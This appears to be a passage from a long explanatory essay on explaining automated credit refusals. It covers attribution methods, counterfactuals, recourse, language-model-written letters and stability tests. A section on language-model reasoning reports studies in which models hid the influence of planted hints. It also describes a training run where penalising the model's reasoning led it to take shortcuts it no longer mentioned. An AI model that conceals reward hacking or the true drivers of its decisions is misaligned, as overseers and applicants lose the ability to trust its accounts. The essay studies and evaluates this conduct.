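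Many analysts instead use all the data on which the lender trained the model. *Do not explain without context* (2021) notes that this answers the different question of why the customer's prediction differs from the average one. Using training data is also legally doubtful. A lender knows who repaid only among people to whom it lent money, so the data will usually cover past borrowers, who are neither all applicants nor the ones who narrowly passed. The lender would have to check that the results are close enough to those of one of the two approved methods.

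It is hard to divide a decision among its factors without comparing the applicant with some reference point. Selbst and Barocas recall Winnie Taylor's hypothetical scorecard with eight factors. An applicant who fell one point short could find all eight listed as principal reasons, because one more point on any of them would have been enough. Ranking the factors by shortfall avoids this absurd result, but it requires choosing whom to compare the applicant with. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) observes that tabular data, such as loan files, rarely has a neutral reference point.

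### Reference groups in larger models

The scorecard figures were invented to make the leading reason change, so they do not show how often that would happen in practice. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how often the leading reason changed in simulated credit files. They trained boosted trees on the files, set a cut-off that refused the riskiest 20%, and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They used two reference groups, each of 50 people who had narrowly passed. One group was chosen at random, and the other contained the people whom the trees treated most like the refused person.

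Switching from one group to the other changed the leading reason for 32% of the refused applicants. When Sudjianto and Burakov replaced the trained model with the true formula behind the simulated data, the leading reason changed for only about 7%. A lender might therefore improve its model, making its reasons look more accurate, and still give about a third of refused applicants a different main reason because of its choice of group, which the CFPB leaves open. The CFPB's comment mentions applicants "at or slightly above the minimum passing score" but does not say whether the lender may pick only those who resemble the person it refused.

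One simulated applicant had a seriously overdue account and had used 53% of their credit card limits. The random group had also used 53%, but only about half of them had ever been late with a payment, so the overdue account came out as by far the main reason. Everyone in the more similar group had been late at some point, but they had used only 27% of their limits, so card borrowing became the main reason in that comparison. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was so large, and it was smaller in most cases.

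The more closely the comparison group matches the applicant on late payments, the less of the decision late payments can explain, even though comparing similar applicants may seem fairer. A lender that wanted to keep a factor out of its letters could therefore compare the applicant with people who share it.

The same applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, and this counted against them when they were compared with the random group. The attribution was correct, because Sudjianto and Burakov had built the simulation so that a short credit history reduced the risk of people who used their cards heavily. A US notice would need to give only "length of credit history" as the reason, and almost everyone would take that to mean the history was too short.

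Related factors make it even harder to turn numbers into reasons. In an example by Nair and colleagues, a neural network used ten factors, three of which measured overdue accounts. For one refused applicant, those three got 31%, 29% and 17% of the difference from the reference, and the age of the applicant's credit history got 27%. (Other factors were slightly negative.) A notice with four reasons would have mentioned overdue accounts three times. When Nair and colleagues swapped the related factors together, overdue accounts got 76% as a group. Grouping makes the notice shorter and clearer, but it can hide what the lender needs to name. As Sudjianto and Burakov point out, a lender cannot tell from a large number for card borrowing whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

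Attributions are also a poor guide to how much the lender learns about risk from a factor. Sudjianto and Burakov measure this separately, as the change in the odds of default when someone who knows the rest of the file learns one more fact. For the refused applicants, card borrowing contributed 0.42 on average to the gap from the random group, on a logarithmic scale of odds. Once the rest of the file was known, it added only 0.19 to the evidence of default, because late payments and recent credit applications already reflected much of the same financial stress. The two figures use different comparisons, so the lender can't subtract one from the other. The notice is based on the first figure, but an applicant who asks why card borrowing is a proper ground for refusal would need something like the second.

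### Two faults that count only together

In a model more complex than the scorecard, two facts may matter only in combination. For example, a reference applicant who has never missed a payment and has lived at the same address for years scores 100, the pass mark. The refused applicant has missed a payment and moved recently. Model A deducts 20 points only if both are true, while Model B deducts 10 points for each.

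| Applicant's record | Score under model A | Score under model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fault | 100 | 100 |
| Missed payment only | 100 | 90 |
| Short residence only | 100 | 90 |
| Both | 80 | 80 |

Under model A, if the analyst swaps in the missed payment first, the score stays at 100, and it then drops by 20 when the short residence follows. In the other order, the residence costs nothing and the missed payment costs 20. The average is:

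- missed payment: ½ × (0 − 20) = −10
- short residence: ½ × (−20 + 0) = −10

Under model B, each fault lowers the score by 10 points in either order, so the attributions are again −10 and −10. Both applicants score 80 and would get the same reasons in the same order of importance. But if the missed payment turned out to be somebody else's, the applicant under model A would score 100 and get the loan, while the applicant under model B would score only 90 and the lender could still refuse.

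Nair and colleagues defend the averaging as the natural way to treat two facts whose effects depend on each other. As a way of dividing the total, it is hard to object to, because model A treats the two faults alike and the symmetry axiom then more or less requires it. But the averaging presents a joint effect as two separate ones, which is not how model A works. A lender could avoid the problem by also reporting how much the score would rise if it removed one fault and changed nothing else. The rise is 20 points for either fault under model A and 10 under model B, so the applicant could see the difference at once.

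Even the equal split depends on the reference. Suppose the lender's reference is a group in which nobody has missed a payment but 90% have moved recently. Their average under model A is still 100. The missed payment now gets −19 and the short residence only −1, because most of the group share it. The short residence would probably not appear in the notice, although the applicant would have got the loan without the recent move. The table of removals candidates had the same flaw, because nearly all of them were male.

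### Following the slope

The rate of change that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used in their training penalty is called the gradient. Multiplying it, for each factor, by the difference between the applicant and the reference gives an attribution. This is quick to compute because it needs only one pass back through a neural network, however many factors there are.

For a model in which facts interact, the results may not add up. Suppose model A measured each fault on a scale from 0 to 1, with m for missed payments and s for short residence:

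score = 100 − 20ms

For the refused applicant, m and s are both 1. A small change in either one moves the score at a rate of −20, so the two attributions add up to −40, twice the actual loss.

Integrated gradients correct this by following the slope along the whole way from the reference to the applicant. In the form that Sundararajan and Najmi give, the attribution for factor j is

(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xⱼ dα

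where x is the applicant, x′ is the reference and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the applicant. At each point on the way, m and s both equal α, so the slope for m is −20α. Its average over the whole path is −10, and the same goes for s. The attributions now add up to −20, but they are also the same as model B's again. The plain gradient did at least tell the two models apart.

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation are older methods that pass the score back through a network layer by layer. Lundberg and Lee showed that both are also comparisons with a reference. In layer-wise relevance propagation, the reference is a network with every unit at zero, which may not correspond to any possible applicant.

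None of this works for boosted trees, because their scores stay flat until a fact crosses some threshold and then jump, so there is no useful slope to follow. Nair and colleagues think lenders should avoid such jumps, because they see no way to justify one to a person who was refused when someone almost identical was accepted. The same objection applies to scorecards that award points in bands. On the old card that Taylor described, an applicant lost nine points on the day they had been at their address for six months. A lender could avoid the jumps by using smooth curves, as in the additive models described earlier. It would then not need to estimate the attributions, but it would still have to choose a reference group.

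## Saying what would have changed the decision

An applicant who reads that their payment record lowered their score by 18 points still does not know how good the record had to be to get the loan. A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the facts that would have led to approval. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that companies should provide such explanations for automated decisions whenever somebody asks. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have approved it if the applicant had earned £45,000. They hoped these explanations would help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without the company having to disclose how its model works.

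### Searching for the nearest approval

When a lender trains a model, the program keeps the old loans fixed and adjusts the weights. To find a counterfactual, it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant. Wachter and colleagues look for the altered file x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, x is the applicant's real file and y′ is the score they need, which is 100 for the example loan. The first term penalises a file that misses the target, and d penalises distance from the real file. The program keeps raising λ until the score is close enough to the target. If λ is too low, the program might return a file that is very like the real one but scores only 85. Wachter and colleagues also start the search from several random files, because a search can get stuck. The different end points can serve as alternative explanations.

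Nobody needs a search program for the scorecard. The applicant has 80 points and lacks 20:

| Change in the applicant's points | New total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 22 to 42 | 100 | Approved |
| Payment record from 20 to 40 | 100 | Approved |
| Length of residence from 10 to 25, the maximum | 95 | Refused |
| Debt from 28 to 40, the maximum | 92 | Refused |
| Length of residence from 10 to 25 and debt from 28 to 33 | 100 | Approved |
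| Five more points on every factor | 100 | Approved |

If a point counts as the same distance on every factor, the four approvals in the table are equally near. So is every other way of adding exactly 20 points, of which there are 1,616 in whole points. No single factor has to change, because the applicant can always make up the points on other factors. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes this problem in general terms, dividing counterfactuals into necessary reasons, which are concise but may not exist, and sufficient reasons, which always exist but can be very numerous.

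### What counts as near

To choose among so many answers, the lender needs a measure of distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much people typically differ on factor k. It is the median distance of people's values from the median value. A change therefore counts as small if many people differ by that much.

Suppose the MAD is 10 points for income, 8 for payment record and less for the other two factors. A change of 20 points is then a distance of 2 for income and 2.5 for payment record, so the lender tells the applicant about income. Another lender might use the same scorecard but have customers who all earn similar amounts, with a MAD of only 5 for income. The distances would then be 4 and 2.5, and that lender would tell the same applicant about their payment record. If a lender added up squared changes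 instead, without the MAD, the nearest approval would have five more points on every factor, and the explanation would have to list all four. Wachter and colleagues prefer their formula partly because it tends to change only a few facts.

Wachter and colleagues tried several measures of distance on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each of five students, they searched for changes to these inputs that would have produced an average predicted grade. The data coded white students as 0 and black students as 1, but the first search returned values for race such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they allowed only 0 or 1, the search returned grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4 for students whose real averages were 3.7 and 2.7. The measure based on the median absolute deviation (MAD) kept the grade averages unchanged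 and changed the exam scores by plausible amounts.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that the spread of the data has little to do with how hard a change would be for the person. An extra year in a job might count the same as $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. One applicant might gain 20 points of income from a promotion they are about to get, while another would have to take a second job at night. A lender could tailor its advice only by asking about people's health, families and plans, which few borrowers would welcome.

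### Which true statement the lender sends

The applicant lost 15 points for length of residence, the factor that might stand in for national origin. If the lender correctly writes that 20 more points for income would have been enough, the applicant will not learn that their recent move counted. They might suspect it and ask whether a longer stay would have got them the loan. The lender could truthfully answer no, because full marks for residence would have brought the total only to 95. But the applicant would then have been five points short instead of 20. Of the three shortest statements of what would have led to approval, only the one about residence and debt would show that residence counted.

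The law school test had the same result with race. For both black students, the final statements listed being white as one of the changes that would have led to a different score. For the three white students, the statements mentioned only the exam score, although the same model had scored all five. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that race affected the prediction, but a counterfactual that doesn't change race is not evidence that race had no effect.

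Barocas and colleagues think this is a serious danger, because a search for the easiest changes tends to skip traits that people cannot change. They also point out that lenders set interest rates as well as approve loans. A lender could tell an applicant how to qualify for an expensive loan, and the applicant might never learn what a cheaper one would have required.

US lenders have less freedom, because an adverse action notice must include the principal reasons. Payment record is one of this applicant's two largest shortfalls under both of the CFPB's methods, so a notice that listed only income would probably be unlawful, even though a higher income alone could have changed the result. According to Barocas and colleagues, principal reasons are meant to show what counted heavily against someone, while counterfactuals are meant to show the nearest way to get a different answer.

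A lender could send several counterfactuals and let the applicant choose among them. This would make it harder to hide a factor, but Barocas and colleagues note that people could work out the model from enough counterfactuals, and many businesses use counterfactuals to avoid revealing their models. A lender willing to reveal that much could send its scorecard instead, if it uses one.

### From a different file to a different life

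A counterfactual describes an application that the lender would have accepted, but the applicant may not be able to produce it. Recourse recommends actions that would get the applicant a better decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) show in *Algorithmic Recourse* that lenders cannot simply turn a counterfactual into recourse.

In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 is $25,000 short. The counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of any increase in salary, a raise to $85,000 would also bring the applicant's savings to $28,000, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. The applicant would then need a raise of only $10,000, rather than the $25,000 raise in the salary counterfactual.

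Side effects can also work against the applicant. Suppose the refused borrower in the scorecard example finds a job in another city that raises their points for income to 42. They have done what the lender described, but the move reduces their points for residence from 10 to zero. They score 90, and the lender refuses them again. If the lender never mentioned residence, they had no reason to look for a job nearby.

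To give reliable advice, the lender needs a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each fact depends on others. It can then search for the cheapest action instead of the nearest file:

minimise cost(a), subject to f(x after a) ≥ 100

"x after a" is the applicant's file after the action has had all its effects, including effects on facts the applicant did not set out to change. Karimi and colleagues prove that making the changes a counterfactual lists is generally guaranteed to produce the file it describes only if the changed facts do not affect any others.

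Lenders rarely have such a causal model. Their records might show that people who have moved recently have more debt, but not how moving would affect one person's debt. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) warns that recommendations based on a wrong causal model can fail, and proposes averaging over many possible models instead of relying on one.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models, partly because people can use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their data. This is a good argument when the data is wrong. If the missed payment belongs to somebody with the same name, correcting the error will not change the applicant's income or address. The applicant can see that the 40 points for a clean record would have got them the loan and ask the lender to correct the file. They would need a causal model only to decide what to do over the next year.

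### Getting only part of the way

Even when an applicant can make the suggested change, it takes time, and she may fall short of the target or exceed it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account whose bank advises her to increase her balance to $14,000. She plans to save for two years, assuming that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and that saving a little more than $14,000 will do no harm. If the model is irregular, both assumptions could be wrong, and she cannot tell from the counterfactual. Günther and colleagues want lenders to state such limits on an "explanation card".

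The old scorecard that Taylor described had this fault. An applicant who had been at their address for a year would have lost points by staying before gaining any, and the quickest way to gain points was to move house.

### Advice that stops working

Lenders retrain their models. Suppose the borrower spends a year raising their income to the level that earned 42 points, but the lender's new scorecard gives only 36 points for it. If nothing else has changed, they score 94 instead of 100.

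Advice can also fail even if the lender doesn't change its model. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) simulated applicants whose circumstances drifted, as they might with inflation. They kept the model fixed and gave the advice-giving methods the correct causal equations. The stronger the trend, the more often the advice failed, even when it included a safety margin. They also prove that for any fixed margin, there is some trend and delay for which the advice will fail. Their own method does better by forecasting the trend, so it depends on the forecast.

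The advice may even lead to a change in the model that makes the advice useless. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that uses a model to screen job applicants, partly by their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Good programmers tend to be active there, so the company might advise rejected applicants to post more often. But applicants can use software to generate daily posts. If many do, activity will no longer indicate skill, and the next version of the model will give it no weight.

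König and colleagues tested this with college admissions data and a model that predicted first-year grades. They simulated rejected applicants who followed their advice, then retrained the model on data that included them. Among applicants who had followed ordinary counterfactuals, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80%. It did not fall when the advice was limited to changes that would really improve their grades. The drop was this large partly because König and colleagues made it easier to change a sign of ability than a cause of it. They also built an example in which advice to get a degree fails after retraining, even though a degree is a real improvement. Still, they make a strong case for recommending only changes that improve the person's real qualifications.

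Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could promise by contract to approve anyone who makes the stated change within a set time. This would protect the borrower who raised their income to 42 points. It would also make lenders more careful about what they recommend, because they would have to lend even to people who had improved their scores without becoming more likely to repay.

### How far the Court of Justice's suggestion goes

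The Dun & Bradstreet ruling gives counterfactuals some support. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it "could in particular be appropriate" to describe how different data would have affected the result. But the court offered this as one way of meeting a wider duty to explain which data the company used, and how. An applicant told only that a higher income would have changed the decision does not learn that the lender also used their payment record, residence and debt.

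The lender would come closer to an adequate explanation by stating the total the applicant would have reached with full marks on each factor in turn: 108 for income, 105 for payment record, 95 for length of residence and 92 for debt. The applicant could then see all four factors and which two could each have changed the result alone. In Germany the lender would probably also have to state the factors' weights, given what the Federal Court of Justice expects of SCHUFA.

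In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that counterfactuals would "meet and exceed" the GDPR's requirements, because they thought the regulation required only a general overview of the system. The Court of Justice has since read it as requiring more, so a single counterfactual is unlikely to be enough.

They also acknowledged that a counterfactual does not explain why a model treats income as relevant and cannot supply the statistical evidence needed to test a model for bias. If the lender's statement mentions residence and debt, the applicant can check the date of their move and the size of their debts. But the statement, like the scorecard, contains no evidence that recent movers are worse at repaying.

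## Explanations that language models write

Few refused applicants could do much with "payment record: −18, length of residence: −10". A lender can have a language model turn such figures into a letter. Language models are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to continue a passage with likely words, and they can write a clear and polite letter about almost anything. Evite and colleagues report that financial institutions are experimenting with such letters and with summaries for call-centre staff, relationship managers and compliance officers.

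A lender could use a language model in three ways:

- The language model reads the applicant's file, refuses the loan, and gives reasons when somebody asks for them.
- The language model writes out its reasoning, often at length, and then decides.
- A scorecard or some other model refuses the loan, an analyst calculates the attributions, and the language model only puts them into sentences.

If the language model only reports on another model, staff can compare the letter with the attributions. If the language model makes the decision itself, they can only compare its stated reasons with its own computation, which nobody can read directly. Researchers therefore test those reasons by experiment.

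### Planting a hint

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model produces an explanation by the same process as its answer, without any information about how it reached that answer. If the lender's model refuses the applicant and then writes "because of your payment record", it has written a likely explanation for a file that contains a missed payment. It might write the same explanation if an employee had refused the applicant because of worries about their debts.

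The usual test is to plant something in the input. Suppose the model approves a file. The tester adds the line "the branch manager would turn this one down" and runs the file again. If the model now refuses, the added line probably made the difference, and the tester reads the explanation to see whether it mentions the manager. Over many files, the score is

faithfulness = refusals that mention the added line ÷ refusals that the added line caused

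Files where the decision stayed the same don't count, because they show no sign that the line had any effect. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses this design with quiz questions, adding a sentence in which a Stanford professor favours a wrong or at least different answer. The tester should run each file several times, because language models can give different answers to the same input.

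Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) made this kind of test well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 some worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, followed by a question with a different right answer. Across 13 kinds of reasoning question, biases like this one cut accuracy by up to 36%. The models wrote explanations supporting their wrong answers, and only one of the 426 that Turpin and colleagues checked mentioned the bias.

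A lender would worry more about facts that are already in the file. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) uses a second language model to rewrite the input so that one fact changes and the rest of the text still makes sense, then estimates how much each fact affects the answers. The facts that mattered can then be compared with those the explanation presents as important. On questions designed to reveal social bias, some explanations hid its influence, and on medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer. The same method would work on the refused loan. If changing the applicant's birthplace changed the decision but the explanation mentioned only income, the explanation would be unfaithful in the way that matters most to a court.

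### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning that a model writes before its decision is more likely to be the real reasoning than an explanation written afterwards, which can't affect the result. Once the model has written "the applicant missed a payment in March", that sentence becomes part of the text from which it computes the answer, so it can change the answer. Researchers can test for such an effect by cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake or rewording it, and seeing whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews these tests, notes that the results depend on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

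Reasoning can affect a model's answer and still leave out something important. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave hints to two reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long reasoning before they answer. The six kinds of hint included a user's suggested answer and a message that gave the model the answer through unauthorised access. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a lender should not treat length as evidence that an explanation is complete.

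Both models are now old, and reasoning models may do better than that study suggests. *Lie to Me* cites another test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary language models, although the test used only one kind of hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects to testing with hints, and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Any account of a decision leaves something out, and a model might follow a hint to an answer and then also find good grounds for it. That is a reasonable defence of an incomplete explanation, but it would not help a US lender much, because an adverse action notice may not leave out a principal reason, and a line that turned an approval into a refusal surely counts as one.

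### What happens when a developer penalises the reasoning

A developer can also make reasoning less faithful by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to get a good grade without doing the task properly. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

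Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, even as its reasoning mentioned them less. If the number of shortcuts rose by as much, then by the end the model was taking about four times as many shortcuts that its reasoning didn't mention. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the drop.

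A lender could easily make the same mistake by deliberately penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning. Its compliance staff might penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentions where an applicant was born. The model might then stop mentioning birthplace but continue to use it. Its reasoning would look better to a regulator, even though it had become weaker evidence of how the model makes decisions. One small run on other tasks cannot show how often this would happen with loans, but Google takes the risk seriously enough not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

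Other researchers have tried to train models to describe their own decisions accurately. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats or loans according to randomly chosen weights, without telling it the weights. The model could then report the weights fairly accurately, and further training improved its reports, including on choices it had not practised. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on measurements of their inner workings and of which input words affected their output. A model generally learned to explain itself better than a different model could explain it.

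This is promising because a refused applicant in Germany may be entitled to the weights. But the researchers had to measure the weights another way to know that the reports were accurate. Until such reports can be relied on without that check, a lender would do better to send the applicant the measured weights.

### An invented reason for the refusal

Most lenders already have a scoring model and would want the language model only to write the letter. Suppose the example lender compares the refused applicant with people who narrowly qualified, and gives the language model the line "length of residence: 10 points below the reference". The model may write:

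"You have moved recently, which suggests instability and a higher risk of missed repayments."

The lender can confirm that residence lowered the score, because the applicant got 10 points and the comparison group averaged 20. It would have to check the file to confirm that the applicant moved recently, since a low score for residence doesn't necessarily mean a short stay. Nobody has established that a recent move suggests instability, because the weight for residence reflects only a pattern in the old loans.

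The applicant asked why a recent move is a proper ground for refusal, and the invented part of the sentence looks like an answer. Someone who had moved to take a permanent job might write back with proof that their life is stable, which would not change their score. Or they might give up, thinking that the lender had studied the matter.

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, call such additions "assumptions", meaning general claims that nobody can check against the attributions. They treat assumptions as a normal part of a good explanation. Their prompt asked for short suggestions about why each factor might have counted, so it is unsurprising that their models supplied them. It is uncertain how often models do so without being asked, because researchers have mostly counted mistakes that they can check against the attributions.

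### How often the letters are wrong

Those mistakes are common in cheaper models. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) took 100 unfavourable predictions from each of four datasets, which covered German loans, Saudi employees, Portuguese pupils and US law students. They gave five language models each person's details and the three largest SHAP values, and asked for an explanation addressed to that person. The table shows how often the explanations got a factor's direction right, meaning whether it counted for or against the person.

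| Language model | German loans | All four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% | 71.2% |

Each letter covered three factors, so even the best model's 2% error rate on loans could put a mistake in up to six of every 100 letters. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes. But a lender that doesn't want to send customers' files to an outside company may run a small model on its own computers, and the small models did worst.

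In 86% of these errors, the letter presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. A letter could well make this mistake about the refused applicant's level of debt, which compared well with that of people who narrowly qualified. The German loan data contained several values that sound unfavourable but counted in an applicant's favour, such as having no current account or a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o mini never described such values correctly.

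The errors also affected women more than men. Among the Saudi employees, having one to five years' experience always counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. It wrote that more experience "correlates with stability and commitment", which is similar to the invented reason about residence. More women than men had one to five years' experience, so the model got the direction of the most important factor right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Hiding each person's sex would not have helped, because the error depended on their experience.

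Sometimes the models misstated the facts in ways that supported the decision. Two of them told pupils who had never failed a class that their records showed past difficulties. GPT-4o mini told employees who had received outside job offers that they had received few.

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had seen the same tendency when they reversed the direction of every factor before passing the figures on. The four models they tested changed 15% to 31% of the directions back, apparently because claims such as "scoring goals reduced the team's chances" made no sense. Those changes happened to be correct. On Taylor's old scorecard, however, two years at an address earned fewer points than two months, so the same tendency would produce a sensible but false letter, which a US lender is not allowed to send.

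Careful instructions do not reliably prevent this. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit model and gave a language model only the four main factors for each applicant, with signs showing which way each counted. In one case they checked, the text reversed the direction of three of the four. This was only one case, with a very small language model, but the set-up was common. They conclude that lenders have to check the text after the model has written it.

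### True reasons that still mislead

An explanation can also be accurate and leave the applicant no better off. For *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) collected 141,750 explanations that 20 language models wrote for refusals under fixed rules, including the US rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets over the $100,000 limit and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to exclude them. The model mentioned only the assets. If the family reduced their assets and applied again, they would be refused because of the home.

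When several rules excluded someone, 37% of the explanations that fully stated at least one true ground did not give the person enough information to change the decision. The strongest commercial models gave enough in 92% to 99% of these cases, but most of the reasoning models fell below 80% when there were four or more independent grounds. A second language model used to check the letters passed nearly all of them when asked whether the stated reasons were correct, but a strong model found most of the failures when asked whether acting on the letter would work.

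Public authorities should be especially careful, since they often apply rules of this sort and may have to state every ground. The simplest remedy in the study was to ask the model for every rule that led to the refusal. This helped every open model that had room to improve.

### Limiting the letter to checked statements

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) automates the check that Pratama and Tseng call for. One language model writes the explanation, and another lists the rank, direction and value that the text gives for each factor. An ordinary program compares the list with the SHAP figures and returns any errors to the first model, which tries again. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, three rounds reduced the number of unfaithful explanations by 90%.

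The sentence about instability would pass this check. It mentions the right factor, in the right direction, and the figures contain nothing that contradicts "suggests instability". A lender that wants to use the text as legal reasons therefore needs a stricter rule, under which the letter may contain only statements that match something on record. For the refused loan, these could be:

- the facts about the applicant that the scorecard used;
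- the points for each factor, the maximum available, the total and the cut-off;
- the principal reasons, and the group with which the lender compared the applicant;
- an explanation of why a factor counts, but only in words that the lender's staff have approved and can support with evidence.

A program or an employee would strike out everything else. The remaining letter would be less friendly than the first version, but entirely true. It might read: "You received 10 of the 25 points for length of residence. Applicants who narrowly qualified received 20 on average."

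A US lender could leave out the remark about instability without any legal disadvantage, but including it could break the law because the lender would be citing something it never scored. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) connects the rule against citing unscored factors with the law's aim of preventing discrimination, since a lender could otherwise hide discrimination behind a harmless reason.

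The lender should also withhold from the model any facts that aren't needed for the letter. When Van den Bulck and colleagues gave the models each person's race, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to 38% of non-white law school applicants, but only 12% of white ones, that race or sex had not affected the decision. These assurances took up space in a letter of limited length, so non-white applicants learned less about the rest of their file.

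None of this works if the language model itself refused the loan, because the lender then has no points to compare the letter with. The lender could change the facts one at a time and measure the effect, as Matton does, but then the measurements would be the explanation and the model's own account would add little. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) similarly concludes that, for credit models, language models are best at putting auditable rankings of factors into words and should not replace the methods that produce those rankings.

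A lender that follows these limits will produce something close to a form letter, which it may not need a language model to write. The model would be more useful for translating the letter, or for answering an applicant who asks what "length of residence" means, provided the lender checks those replies in the same way.

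## Checking that an explanation is true of the model

A letter can match the lender's figures and still be wrong, because the figures may misdescribe the model. On the scorecard, anyone can subtract 20 from 38 to verify that the applicant's payment record was 18 points below the reference. For a neural network or boosted trees, the 18 would come from a separate calculation that might be faulty. A reviewer, such as the lender's own validation staff or a regulator's expert, can test that calculation in five ways. All of them require running the model on altered files, which the applicant cannot do.

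### Running the explanation again

The easiest test is to calculate the same explanation twice. For the scorecard, the results must be identical because the analyst can work through all 24 orders of the four factors. Any difference would mean there is a bug. LIME, and SHAP when there are many factors, usually rely on random samples, so their results vary from run to run. If the variation changes which reasons appear in the letter, the letter depends partly on chance and the analyst needs more samples. The reviewer should start the random number generator from a different point each time, because using the same point makes the figures match without making them more accurate.

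In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) measured this variation for a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The model predicted from US census data whether people earned more than $50,000, and Patel explained its predictions for 120 people several times each. Between two runs, age's share of the total attribution typically changed by 0.09 percentage points with SHAP and 0.44 with LIME. The three largest factors usually stayed the same. Patel did not give the two methods equal amounts of computation, so LIME's explanations might vary less with more samples.

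Software often reports two figures that are poor substitutes for this test. The first is the sum of the SHAP values. Patel's values always added up to the right total, but the method guarantees this even when the individual values are unstable. The second is LIME's measure of how well its simple formula fits the model for cases similar to the person's. In Patel's test, the formula typically accounted for only about 55% of the variation in the model's output, and this figure barely changed even when the attributions did.

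### Changing the applicant slightly

The reviewer next makes a small change to the file, such as adding €10 to the applicant's monthly income, and explains the result again. If the main reason changes but the score hardly does, two almost identical applicants would get letters giving different reasons. The reviewer also has to check the score, because a small change can move the applicant into another band of points, in which case the explanation should change.

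Many lenders group ages into bands without thinking about explanations. Patel tested this change by replacing each person's exact age with the midpoint of one of three equally wide bands, while keeping the trained model the same. The predicted class changed for only 5.8% of people, and a standard measure of accuracy fell from 0.914 to 0.910. Yet the SHAP value for age typically moved 59 times as far as it did between two runs on unchanged data. For 94% of people, it moved further than almost any rerun had moved it, although their predicted class stayed the same. With ten bands, the typical movement was only two to three times the run-to-run variation.

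The order of the factors barely changed, and the top three usually stayed the same. A US notice that only lists factors would therefore normally pass this test, but a letter that gave the attributions might not. Some of the change in the attributions was legitimate. Patel shows that for SHAP, banding the ages amounts to explaining the same model for a person of a slightly different age, compared with a group whose ages have also shifted. LIME's attributions moved further than its own run-to-run variation in only two of the six versions Patel tried, partly because that variation is so large.

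Stability also depends on the model. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scores explanations for stability, where a higher score means more stable. On German loan data, LIME's explanations scored 0.791 for a random forest and between 0.636 and 0.713 for three kinds of boosted trees. A lender could reasonably use such a score to choose between two equally accurate models.

### Replacing the named factors

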